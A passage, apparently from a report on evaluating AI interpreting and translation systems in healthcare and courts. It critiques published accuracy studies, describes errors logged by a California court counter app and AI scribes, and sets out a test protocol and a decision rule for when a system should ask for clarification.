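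The finding on linguistic errors is weaker. The counts allow a test statistic anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1, depending on how the errors coincided, so the difference might not be significant. The published value of 7.12 also conflicts with the paper's separate statistics for common and less common languages, which together imply 5.76. All these tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 84 passages as independent, although the same 14 recur in every language.

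The table also shows more clinical errors than linguistic ones for the app in Burmese and Swahili, even though the clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as partly or totally wrong. The linguistic column probably counts only the totally wrong passages. If so, the clinician found clinically significant errors in passages marked partly wrong, which the researchers had defined as leaving the clinical meaning basically intact. Clinicians should therefore grade every discrepancy, even those that look minor to a linguist.

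#### Was the comparison fair?

The app and the interpreters worked from different audio. A researcher reading aloud may speak more clearly than a busy doctor, which would help the app. But reading a rambling transcript aloud can remove the pauses and stresses that show where one thought ends and the next begins. The results don't show which effect was larger. A fair test would use the same recording for both.

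Back-translation let the team score six languages without finding a bilingual doctor for each. But, as in Jackson and colleagues' study, the second translation can add errors or turn a garbled rendition into sensible English. In one example, "cyst" came back as "swelling", which could have happened at either step. Bilingual reviewers who compare the rendition directly with the source avoid this problem.

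Two researchers checked their agreement on 20 passages, then one coded the app's renditions and the other coded the interpreters'. If one was stricter, part of the measured gap between the app and the interpreters comes from that difference in strictness. Each researcher should have coded half of the app's renditions and half of the interpreters'.

The interpreters also had less experience than the earlier version's abstract suggests by calling them "certified". Each had completed one of two four-week courses in 2024 or 2025, and none held certification from the National Board of Certified Medical Interpreters. The researchers refer to "our Amharic interpreter", so there was probably only one interpreter per language. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinical errors attributed to humans, and the app made four in Amharic. In the other five languages combined, the app made clinical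 errors in 24 of 70 passages and the interpreters in one.

A hospital should therefore treat the 4.8% as describing only the six people tested. The gap might be larger with interpreters who have years of experience, or smaller with other recent trainees.

### Prepared speeches, interviews and live dialogue

The kind of speech matters as much as the choice of interpreter. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All interpreted simultaneously from English into Chinese. The sources were a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding fed the recordings directly into the systems, so room noise and re-reading did not affect their output.

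Two experienced interpreters divided each text into about 25 key messages and counted errors. A major error distorted, contradicted or omitted a key message, and five minor errors counted as one major error. The best system beat 22 of the 26 people on the first half of the prepared speech and 21 on the second. On the interview, the best system beat only three people on the first half and ten on the second.

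On the first half of the interview, the three best systems had about the same total scores as the four humans nearest to them, but they made different kinds of errors. The systems averaged 11 major distortions of meaning and 0.33 major omissions, while the four humans averaged 5.75 and 5.5. In the clinical recordings that Nápoles and colleagues studied, doctors graded substitutions as serious about twice as often as omissions. An AI interpreter with the same total score as a human could therefore be more dangerous in a clinic.

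Ding's results do not show directly how the systems would perform in medicine or in court. The speakers differed along with the type of speech, the human interpreters had an automatic transcript to help them in half of their performances, and the raters scored the systems' on-screen text without hearing a voice. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to approve a system just because it handles tidy scripts well.

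In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate's conversation mode in five languages. In 2023, interpreters playing parents and clinicians playing doctors used the app to act out a visit about a feverish child. They could read a transcript of their own words and repeat a passage up to twice if the app had transcribed it wrongly. No human interpreter handled the same visit, so the study measured the app's accuracy but did not compare it with a human interpreter's.

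The app misinterpreted 26 of 109 passages in Spanish and 17 in Mandarin. The speakers caught and corrected 19 of the Spanish errors but only three of the Mandarin ones, so Mandarin ended up with more uncorrected errors, 14 compared with seven. Only a test with live speakers can reveal this difference in correction, although bilingual professionals who know they are testing an app probably check the transcript more carefully than a worried parent would.

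The app was also less accurate when translating into English than out of it. The Georgia State study used only doctors' speech, so it did not test the other direction, in which patients describe their symptoms.

### A result in Spanish doesn't carry over to Somali

Written translation provides the clearest evidence on differences between languages. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), translators at Seattle Children's Hospital scored two versions of 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to families. One version was by professional translators and the other by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, and the scorers did not know which was which. The table shows how many sections contained an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

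| Language | AI | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The AI's average across the four languages would be 48%, which is not representative of its results in either Spanish or Somali. Even the Spanish result looks less reassuring for whole documents, which are what families receive. Eight of the 34 AI translations contained at least one clinically important error, compared with four of the professional ones, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

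The hospital chose an older kind of translation program because its staff worried that a large language model might invent content. Newer models do better in some languages. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions accurate. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, accuracy was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

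Which product translates better may depend on the language. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites earlier work in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese.

The gap between languages is narrower in the strongest current models. In *HealMed*, five leading commercial models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points lower on medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text, such as English and Spanish. One open model scored 26.8 points lower. *HealMed* tests medical knowledge with written questions, and a model that can answer them in Swahili may still mishear a Swahili speaker, so a hospital that serves Swahili speakers has to test the system in spoken Swahili.

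### What automatic scores measure

Human reviewers are expensive, and for some languages they are hard to find, so developers often use automatic scores. One older score, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation, so it gives a lower score to a correct translation that uses different words. COMET, a newer score, comes from a model trained to predict human ratings.

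Embedding similarity compares meanings more directly. A model turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which equals 1 when they point the same way. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of an arrow.

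*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) used this method on four leading models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 patient leaflets from English into eight languages and back. The researchers compared the two English versions using an embedding model called LaBSE. Average similarity ranged from 0.921 for Gemini to 0.987 for Claude. Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955), which make up little of the text on the web, scored about the same as Spanish (0.954).

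These figures show that the translations stayed on topic and kept most of the content, but not that they were safe. "Take this medicine with food" and "Do not take this medicine with food" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings can be very close. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction. In a leaflet of several hundred words, one such error might barely change the score.

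Translations by human professionals scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when translated back into English in the same way, below both Claude and GPT-5.1. This probably reflects style more than accuracy, because a translation that follows the English closely tends to come back as similar English. Another limitation, then, is that a professional who rephrases a sentence so that patients will understand it may get a lower score for a better translation.

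The researchers also found that the four models' translations resembled one another, and they treat this as evidence of accuracy. Comparing translations helps catch a random error by one model, but models trained on overlapping text can make the same mistake, which the comparison would not reveal.

#### Evaluator agents

An evaluator agent uses a language model to look for specific errors. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, describe one designed for simultaneous interpreting. It works as follows:

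1. The agent divides the source speech into segments and lists the facts in it, such as names, quantities and times, and the events, including who did what and under which conditions. It uses the same list to check every system.
2. It looks for each item in the rendition, accepting paraphrases and clear pronouns.
3. It checks facts, events, logic and fluency separately, and then removes duplicate reports of the same error.
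4. Ordinary code subtracts a fixed penalty for each remaining error from 100.

A reviewer can read the agent's list of alleged errors, which makes its result easier to audit than a similarity score. The agent also avoids penalising an interpreter for sensible condensation. Yan and colleagues compared its scores with professional interpreters' ratings of six commercial systems. From English into Chinese, the agent agreed with the interpreters on which system was better in all 15 pairs, compared with 12 for BLEU and nine for COMET. From Chinese into English, it agreed with them on 11, the same as BLEU.

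Its scores for individual outputs were much less reliable, correlating with the human scores at only about 0.43 in both directions. The agent can help a developer choose between two versions of a system, but its scores can't establish that one patient's consultation went well. It reads only text, so it can't judge pronunciation or tone.

Like other averages, its total score can hide a serious error. A rendition loses 12 points for getting a fact of the highest importance wrong, the same as for four three-point fluency faults. A rendition that gave ten times the correct dose but had no other error would score 88 out of 100. Yan and colleagues keep the individual error reports, and a hospital should read those before looking at the total.

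### How many utterances are enough?

A low error rate per utterance can still mean a high chance of a serious error per visit. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of utterances, the chance that it gets through 100 utterances without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The visits that Nápoles and colleagues recorded averaged 92 units of speech, so 100 utterances is roughly one consultation.

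Human interpreters are not far from that. In the same recordings, professionals made 0.7 errors of moderate or high significance per 100 units in person and 1.6 on video. A hospital that demanded zero errors from an AI interpreter would be demanding more than it gets from people. Any interpreter would need a serious error rate below about 1 in 1,950 utterances to keep the chance of at least one serious error in 100 utterances below 5%.

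Showing that serious errors are rare takes a large test. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 utterances, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 utterances, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it makes one, the same claim requires a test of about 4,700 utterances.

The published comparisons are far smaller than this. LingualAI produced 66 renditions, two for each of 33 lines. Even if none had contained a serious error, its true rate of such errors could have been as high as 4.4%. The Arabic interpreter in the Georgia State study made no errors in 14 passages, but their true error rate could still have been as high as 19%.

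Comparing a system with interpreters can take fewer utterances, depending on how many extra errors the hospital will accept. Suppose interpreters make one serious error per 100 utterances and the hospital will accept up to two from the AI. With about 1,200 utterances from each, a system that is as good as the interpreters would have an 80% chance of passing. If the hospital will accept only half an extra error per 100, the same chance requires about 4,900 utterances from each.

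All these calculations assume that errors occur independently. In practice, errors cluster when a speaker has a strong accent or a drug name comes up repeatedly. A hospital should therefore recruit many different speakers, since 3,000 utterances from five people provide less information than 3,000 from a hundred.

### A test protocol

The error coding described earlier for clinics provides the scoring. The steps below add the comparison with human interpreters.

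1. Write down what the test will compare. Record the version and settings of the AI system and the training, certification and experience of the interpreters. Use several interpreters for each language, so that one weak or brilliant person doesn't decide the result.

2. Use live dialogue. Give clinicians and volunteer patients a situation and a set of facts, and let them choose their own words. Include interruptions, corrections, long answers, background noise and regional accents. Run equivalent cases through the AI and the interpreters, and vary which goes first. Both should be free to ask for a repetition, because that is part of interpreting.

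3. Test both directions. A patient describing chest pain is harder to predict than a doctor working through familiar questions.

4. Set a pass mark for every language and apply it to each one alone. If Spanish passes and Somali fails, approve the system for Spanish only. Where the hospital's patients speak a dialect, recruit speakers of that dialect.

5. Grade errors by harm, on the same four-level scale as in the clinical method. Before the test, state the margin as a number of extra serious errors per 100 utterances. Afterwards, publish every serious error alongside the totals, and count separately those that the speakers noticed and corrected.

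6. Check what listeners understood. Ask the patient to explain in her own language what she has to do next, and ask the clinician to write down what the patient reported. Compare both with the facts of the case. Researchers cited in Slator's *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* argue that comprehension and safety are the right measures of medical translation, because a linguistically perfect text can still fail a patient. The volunteers must not know the script, and some visits should take place in a shared language, since patients also misunderstand doctors who speak their own. This step would also show whether weaknesses in clarity and fluency like LingualAI's affect understanding or are merely unpleasant to listen to.

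7. Don't accept the clinician's impression as a substitute. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* cites research on voice translation in which health professionals said they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

8. Retest after every update. A new speech recogniser, translation model, voice or pause setting can fix one error and introduce another. Keep the original recordings and run them through each new version, using an evaluator agent to find likely errors and bilingual reviewers to check a sample of everything, including renditions that the agent passed. Add new conversations each time, because a developer can tune a system to do well on old ones. Require the vendor to announce changes in advance, and withdraw approval for any language that no longer passes.

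## Failures peculiar to AI interpreting systems

AI interpreters leave out or distort parts of what people say, as human interpreters do. They also make mistakes that a competent interpreter would almost never make, such as translating a clerk's remark to a colleague. A test built around typical human errors can miss these mistakes, because volunteers speaking clearly in a quiet room don't create the conditions that cause them.

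### California's court counter app

Some of the most detailed public examples come from California, where courts used a translation app at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. Clerks and members of the public spoke or typed into the app, which transcribed any speech and translated the text.

According to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app launched in July 2021 and handled more than 130 languages and dialects. It ran on Google's translation software, with a customised version for Spanish. The council, which sets policy for the state's courts, intended the app only for short, simple exchanges when staff had no other reasonable way to help someone. Before the pilot, a council working group had scored vendors' products on scripts its own members wrote.

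In August 2026, a group of legal and community organisations published examples of the app's errors that they had obtained through public records requests. Their letter, *Language Access in California Courts* (California Rural Legal Assistance, 2026), says at least 32 county courts used the app at various times between about 2020 and 2026.

The organisations want a qualified person to check every machine translation before the public sees it. They chose the examples themselves and did not calculate an error rate, and most of the dated examples come from 2021 and early 2022. The examples therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often current systems fail. The organisations also attached pages from the courts' own logs, so readers can see what happened before and after many of the errors.

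### Misheard speech

In January 2022, a clerk was helping someone who had been fined $700 fill in a form. The app transcribed part of the clerk's explanation as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated it literally into Spanish. The advocates call the instructions incomprehensible but don't mention that the next entry in the log, 18 seconds later, is a correct instruction to ask the judge to reduce the fine.

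The same log contains a less obvious error. It shows the clerk offering the person "a phone to complete", evidently meaning a form, and the Spanish version said "teléfono". In another conversation, a clerk asked whether someone wanted to tell the judge something. The reply was translated as "Yes, I want Thursday for that", probably because the app transcribed "juez" (judge) as "jueves" (Thursday).

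A clerk dealing with a Punjabi speaker apparently tried five times in 55 seconds to say "no community debt", meaning no debt shared by a married couple. The app transcribed "debt" as "deaths", "deps", "deck" and "deaths" again before getting it right. The clerk could at least see the English transcript and try again. If the app got a Punjabi speaker's words wrong, the speaker would need to be able to read the Punjabi transcript to do the same.

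The advocates also say that the app translated "DUI" (driving under the influence) as "IUD" (a contraceptive device). In their example, the Spanish transcript already contained "DIU", which is Spanish for IUD, so the translation step was correct and a better translation program would not have fixed the error. The person had probably used the English abbreviation in a Spanish sentence, as many Spanish speakers in the United States do, and the speech recogniser had turned it into the Spanish one.

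Human interpreters also mishear people, especially on a bad phone line, but they can recognize that "stinging a judge" makes no sense and ask the clerk to repeat the sentence. The court app translated whatever text it had.

### The wrong voice or the wrong language

In a staff survey attached to the letter, a clerk in San Joaquin County complained that the microphone picked up other clerks' voices, which garbled the message to the customer. The logs appear to contain examples. While a clerk was giving a Chinese speaker instructions about a court hearing, the microphone picked up "I'm like, you just talked to him", which sounds like a remark to a colleague.

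In another case, someone asked in Spanish how much something cost. The next entry from the clerk's microphone began "Bored" and ended "not really too sure like hot". The system translated the ending into Spanish as the clerk not being sure it was sexy. The English could have been an aside or a badly transcribed answer.

An AI interpreting system may struggle to separate voices, whereas an interpreter at the counter can see who is speaking and to whom. A phone interpreter, the nearest human equivalent, may have the same difficulty, but she can ask who said what. A test in which one person speaks at a time into a good microphone would not reveal this problem.

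The evidence for wrong-language errors is weaker. In August 2021, the app transcribed a person's words as "Honda navi" and then "No vivos handanovic". The clerk replied, "Because you don't make sense," and soon afterwards, "We're done." The advocates think the app probably misidentified the language. The log labels the speech as Spanish, and the person's next words, "porque" and "porque señora", were Spanish. The person may have been speaking Spanish that the app failed to recognise, or another language with a few words of Spanish.

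A human interpreter can also be assigned to the wrong language or dialect, but she usually notices within a sentence or two and tells everyone. In this conversation, the clerk blamed the person at the counter for the app's nonsensical output. The log doesn't show what the person needed or whether anyone else helped.

### Sentences translated without their context

In December 2021, a clerk told a Spanish speaker to take a driving test and bring back "that paper". A translation app correctly used "papel", which can mean a document. Sixteen seconds later, the clerk said "Bring the paper" again, and the app used "periódico", which means newspaper. An interpreter who had just translated the first sentence would be very unlikely to make this mistake.

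Legal terms cause similar trouble. When a clerk explained a plea of "no contest", in which a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting guilt, the app told the person in Spanish that there was no competition. An untrained bilingual relative might make the same error, but a court interpreter would know the term, and the setting would help anyone who had heard it before recognize it.

Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a verb, so a translator has to work out what it is. A person who wanted a restraining order told a clerk through a translation app, "Pero tendré miedo si me hace algo" ("But I'll be afraid if he does something to me", though the subject could also be "she" or "you"). The app translated the subject as "you", which made it sound as if the person was afraid of the clerk. The clerk seems to have understood, because they told the person to contact the police.

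Newer systems can avoid some of these errors by using the earlier conversation. LingualAI's refinement stage does this, and a current language model would probably translate "no contest" correctly if given the context that the conversation was about a traffic ticket. But context doesn't always show whom a speaker means. If a system always picks the most likely person, its translations will sometimes accuse the wrong one in a sentence that still fits the conversation.

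### Errors and invented answers in AI-written notes

Context can also help software recover what a human interpreter lost. Rabotin and colleagues tested two AI scribes on 20 scripted interpreter errors, and the scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into their clinical notes. The rates were 80% and 100% for errors in interpreting patients or caregivers, but only 30% and 20% for errors in interpreting doctors.

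The two scribes carried over omissions most often, at rates of 67% and 78%. Both carried over four of the seven substitutions but only one of the four additions. For example, when the interpreter added lemon to a doctor's advice to use honey and a humidifier, neither scribe's note mentioned lemon.

The table gives some cases in which at least one scribe seems to have used the original speech instead of the interpreter's version.

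| Original | Interpreter's error | First scribe's note | Second scribe's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caregiver says that a child wheezes | Leaves out the wheezing | Includes it | Leaves it out |
| A caregiver describes a yellow crust on a rash | Leaves out the crust | Includes it | Leaves it out |
| A doctor says not to use a steroid cream for more than 10 days | Leaves out the limit | Leaves it out | Includes it |
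| A doctor says to take Tylenol every six hours | Says every four hours | Every six hours | Every six hours |
| A doctor asks about black stools or bright red blood | Leaves out black stools | Patient denies both | Patient denies both |

The first scribe officially supported Spanish, which may explain how it recovered the wheezing and the crust. But it carried over the other eight errors in the interpreting of patients' and caregivers' speech. Rabotin and colleagues saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to recognise the Spanish or had recognised it but used the interpreter's English instead.

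Recovering a patient's words is useful but may come too late. By then, the doctor has examined the child and chosen a treatment without hearing about the wheezing, and may be puzzled to find it in the note.

Recovering a doctor's words can do harm because it hides the interpreter's error. The Tylenol notes contain the correct dose, but the patient heard the wrong one, and anyone who reads the notes will assume the patient knows to wait six hours. The figures for doctors' speech are low because the notes recorded what the doctor said, whether or not the patient heard it, so they don't show that those errors were safer.

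The recorded answer about black stools is more worrying, because black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. The doctor asked about both black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked the patient only about bright red blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded a denial of both symptoms. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would probably have written the same thing, but the scribes had access to the Spanish audio, which showed that the interpreter had left out part of the question.

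Rabotin and colleagues counted these unsupported denials as errors carried over from the interpreter. They note that another, "no other hearing problems", recorded for a patient who had said he did not hear well, could also be a hallucination (text the AI invented). Without the unsupported denials, the overall figures fall to 45% and 55%.

The experiment used only twenty scripted errors, played from recordings to products as they stood in August 2025, so it cannot give a reliable rate for today's scribes. But it shows that an evaluator should check a note against what each person said and what each person heard.

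### Why fluent output hides errors

"I have so much money" is harder to spot as an error than "Honda navi". A Punjabi speaker facing a $2,000 charge had said the opposite, according to the advocates' human translator, but the app dropped the "not". The speaker and the clerk seem to have sorted it out. Fourteen seconds later, the clerk's microphone picked up "Not much money", and the speaker then said, "I have no money." The error came to light because this was an unlikely thing to say when told to pay $2,000 at a court counter. A wrong answer about whether the person had children might have passed unnoticed.

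A human interpreter who doesn't know a word often hesitates, starts again or looks uncomfortable, and the listener can take this as a warning. Software can produce a grammatical sentence from a badly misheard one, and a synthetic voice can read it without hesitation. Briva-Iglesias adds that errors accumulate when one AI system works from another's output. For example, an AI scribe may transcribe speech that another program has already translated. Each program turns the previous one's mistake into normal-looking text, so the final reader has fewer clues that something is wrong than the first reader had.

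The California staff survey shows that users' opinions can be a poor measure of accuracy. Ratings of the app's quality and accuracy ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged about 7. One of the two respondents who gave the app a 10 worked at a counter that had not used it yet.

A wrong translation that happens to make sense can have serious consequences. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) mentions a man whom police arrested because software had translated an innocent greeting as a threat. A meaningless translation might have prompted someone to check. The blog is written for interpreters, who compete with this software, but the case illustrates the danger well.

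### One fault in thousands of conversations

A fault in a widely used AI system can recur whenever someone says the same thing, so it can affect far more conversations than one interpreter's bad day.

Suppose human interpreters give 1,000 patients a year the same dosage instruction, with an independent 1% chance of error each time. About 10 patients will hear the wrong dose, and more than 25 is very unlikely. Now suppose all 1,000 patients use one AI system, which has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes it mistranslate this instruction every time. The expected number is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that nobody hears the wrong dose and a 1% chance that all 1,000 patients do. A hospital that looks only at the average error rate will treat these risks as the same.

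Real systems are less consistent than this, as the app's two versions of "paper" show. Repeated errors are also easier to correct and trace. If a reviewer finds that a system mistranslates "no contest", the developer can correct it for everyone, and the court can search its logs for other people who received the wrong translation. A court can't search for past errors by an interpreter whose work wasn't recorded.

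But someone has to review the conversations. According to the Judicial Council of California, an expert reviewed all the app's Spanish conversations to help improve it. The advocates say that nobody did the same for other languages. Even in Spanish, the "no contest" error appeared in November 2023, more than two years after the launch. A later review also doesn't help the person in the conversation unless the court contacts them.

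Training on when to use the app did not become available to pilot courts until 2025, about four years after the launch, according to minutes from the Judicial Council of California (2025). Orange County's court was more careful with written documents. *Navigating AI in court translation*, from the National Center for State Courts, reports that the court hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control and tracked the errors.

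The advocates understand that the courts stopped using the counter app in April 2026. The Judicial Council of California then invited bids for a "next-generation" voice translator. In October, Sleap (2026) reported in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* that the council had cancelled the statewide plan and had said that the service's accuracy and efficiency needed to be reviewed. San Diego's court told Sleap that one of its offices had used the app about once a month and that clerks preferred a telephone service. Staff there also found that the app struggled with people who spoke quickly.

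How much harm the app did is unknown. The press release that accompanied the letter, California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), says such errors cause people to miss court dates and filing deadlines. That is plausible, but the logs cover only the conversations. To find out, the courts would have to trace the app's users and compare what the clerk told them with what they did next.

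### What to add to a test

An evaluator can provoke many of these failures by adding the following to the live conversations:

- **Other voices.** Have two colleagues talk behind the clerk, and have the clerk turn away to answer one of them. Check whether their words reach the other person.
- **Mixed and unexpected languages.** Include people who use English abbreviations in Spanish sentences, and people who speak a different language from the one the clerk selected.
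- **Words that depend on context.** Use "paper", "no contest" and sentences with no stated subject, both at the start of a conversation and halfway through it.
- **Dates, amounts and negatives.** One clerk's deadline came out as "1:17 this date", probably because the app wrote January 17 as a time. Check each of these individually instead of relying on a similarity score.
- **Remarks that sound like requests to the machine.** Include questions and instructions that a general voice model might answer or obey, and check that the other person hears them as the speaker said them.
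- **Swearing and accounts of violence.** Check that the system interprets them at full strength and doesn't refuse.
- **Repeats.** Run the same sentence many times in different voices and at different points in a conversation. If it fails every time, search the logs for real conversations that contain it.

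## When the system should interrupt, ask or warn

An interpreter who mishears a witness is supposed to stop and say so. The codes for court and healthcare interpreters explain when to ask a question, how to correct a mistake and when to report being unable to do the job. An AI interpreter needs to do all three. But human interpreters judge how much doubt justifies an interruption, and a developer has to turn that judgement into a rule.

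### What interpreters do when they are unsure

The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) tells interpreters never to guess, bluff or skip an unclear word. They should ask the judge for permission to have it repeated. An interpreter who missed one word can ask whether the lawyer said "did" or "didn't" before "go to the store". Asking about only that word saves time and shows everyone which word was in doubt.

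An interpreter can hear every word and still lack information she needs to translate. The English word "child" could mean a son or a daughter, and some languages require a choice, so she has to ask. If the other language allows the ambiguity, she should keep it, because the lawyer may have intended it. For example, "Where did the car hit you?" could refer to a place on the road or a part of the body. The manual also tells interpreters not to ask if the lawyer is likely to clear up the confusion with another question.

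Interpreters make these requests openly, as the codes require whenever they speak for themselves. In court, they call themselves "the interpreter" so that the written record doesn't attribute their words to the witness.

Interpreters must also correct their own mistakes. In one of the California manual's examples, later testimony shows that "the crack of thunder" should have been "the crack of a gunshot", and the interpreter tells the judge at the first opportunity. NCIHC's 2005 standards also require correction as soon as possible, but their draft revision lets interpreters choose the best time. The older rule is safer for an AI interpreter, because a patient might leave before a better moment comes. To follow it, the software has to store its earlier renditions and recheck them as it gets more context.

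Finally, interpreters must say when they are unfit to continue. The *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in Nevada* requires them to tell the court immediately if they have any reservation about their competence. The notes to *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.370* extend this to physical conditions, such as a courtroom that is too noisy. Under NCIHC's draft, an interpreter whose language is "close enough" to the patient's, such as Portuguese for a Spanish speaker, should say that the patient needs a different interpreter. An AI interpreter could report similar problems, including background noise, a language it doesn't support and repeated failures to understand the same person.

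Few systems have much ability to interrupt, ask or warn. In *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple point out that speech translation software has a very limited set of actions, such as switching languages or deciding when to start and stop. They suggest that it should learn to signal uncertainty as interpreters do, for example by telling listeners that the speaker may have said "revenue".

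In conference interpreting, a good interpreter may silently correct an obvious slip, such as "million" for "billion". In courts and clinics, an AI interpreter should leave such slips for the speaker to correct.

### A rule for interrupting

The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the rendition contains a harmful error.
- *L* is the harm that the error will do if nobody corrects it.
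- *c* is the cost of interrupting.
- *r* is the chance that asking will fix the error.

If the system says nothing, the expected harm is *pL*. If it asks, the speakers pay the cost *c*, and the error still survives with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is better when

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

***p* > *c* / (*rL*)**

Suppose one interruption does 1 unit of harm and asking fixes nine errors in ten. The table shows how the threshold changes with *L*, the harm from an error. The values of *L* are only illustrative.

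| Content | Harm of an uncorrected error (*L*) | Interrupt if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 5 | 22% |
| Time of an appointment | 25 | 4.4% |
| Drug dose | 100 | 1.1% |
| Guilty plea | 500 | 0.2% |

A system should let an uncertain translation of a remark about the weather pass, but ask about a dose even when its translation is 98% likely to be right. A single confidence threshold for the whole conversation would produce too many questions about the weather or too few about doses.

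Nobody can measure *L* precisely, but a hospital can estimate it by asking clinicians and patients how many needless interruptions they would accept to prevent one wrong dose. If they say 100, *L* is 100 times *c*. Research on speech recognition can help rank the errors by severity. *WER is Unaware* (2025) found that word error rate, the usual measure of recognition accuracy, is a poor guide to patient safety. The metric counts wrong words regardless of meaning, so losing a "not" counts the same as losing an "um". The paper also introduces an AI judge that matched human accuracy in classifying the clinical risk of recognition errors. A developer could run such a judge on recorded conversations to find which kinds of mishearing deserve a high *L*.

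The value of *r* depends on how the system asks. As the California clerk found with "no community debt", repeating a phrase to the same speech recogniser may achieve little. If repetition works only one time in five, the threshold for a dose rises from 1.1% to 5%. The error is just as dangerous, so the system needs a better way to ask, such as having the speaker use different words, spell the drug's name or type the number. After two failed attempts, it should stop asking and call for a human interpreter.

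A system can use the same arithmetic to choose between a spoken question and something less disruptive. Suppose highlighting a dose on the doctor's screen causes a disruption of only 0.1 and leads to a correction one time in five. For *L* = 100, highlighting is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5%, and a spoken question is better above about 1.3%.

The rule treats every interruption as equally disruptive, but a question does more harm when a patient is describing an assault than when she is giving her address. In cross-examination, an interruption can give an evasive witness time to think. Developers can raise *c* for these situations, although the system then has to recognise them.

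A harder problem is that the system needs to know what a sentence is about before it can look up how much harm an error could cause. If the speech recogniser turns a dose into an ordinary phrase, the transcript will look harmless. The previous question offers some protection. If the doctor has just asked about allergies, the system should treat the reply as information about allergies, whatever the transcript says.

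### Where the probability comes from

The rule works only if the system is roughly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match its results. If it gives each of 1,000 renditions a 2% chance of error, about 20 should be wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that raw confidence scores are often miscalibrated but that developers can adjust them during or after training.

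#### The model's own confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A low probability for the chosen token might suggest an error, but it might also mean that several translations are equally good. For example, a model translating "ronchas" may give "hives" and "welts" a probability of only 50% each, even if both would be acceptable.

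Another option is to ask the model for its confidence in a translation. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared five ways of doing this with two measures taken from inside the model. Two open models from 2024 had translated the texts from English into five languages, and human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers asked for confidence in a separate session and did not tell the model that the translation was its own.

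They scored error detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random guessing. A method would score 0.17 if it flagged half of the wrong tokens but only one in ten of its flags was correct.

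Calibration looked better. The researchers grouped tokens by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The best measure was entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability across possible tokens, with an average gap of 5 or 6 percentage points. The gap was 9 to 12 points when the models rated each word with a phrase such as "fairly certain", and about 25 when they used a number.

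Even a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy is too much for a rule whose threshold for a dose is 1.1%. An average can also hide a larger gap where it matters most. Suppose a model is 99% confident in 900 words, of which 98% are correct, and 80% confident in another 100, of which 60% are correct. The average gap is only 2.9 points, but the gap for those 100 words is 20 points.

Small chances of error also compound over a sentence. If each of 20 words independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole sentence has a 90% chance. A developer should therefore calibrate the system's estimate of the probability of a harmful error in the whole utterance, using utterances that bilingual reviewers have graded. As in a test against human interpreters, showing that the true rate of harmful errors in a group is below 1% takes about 300 utterances with none.

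#### Quality estimation

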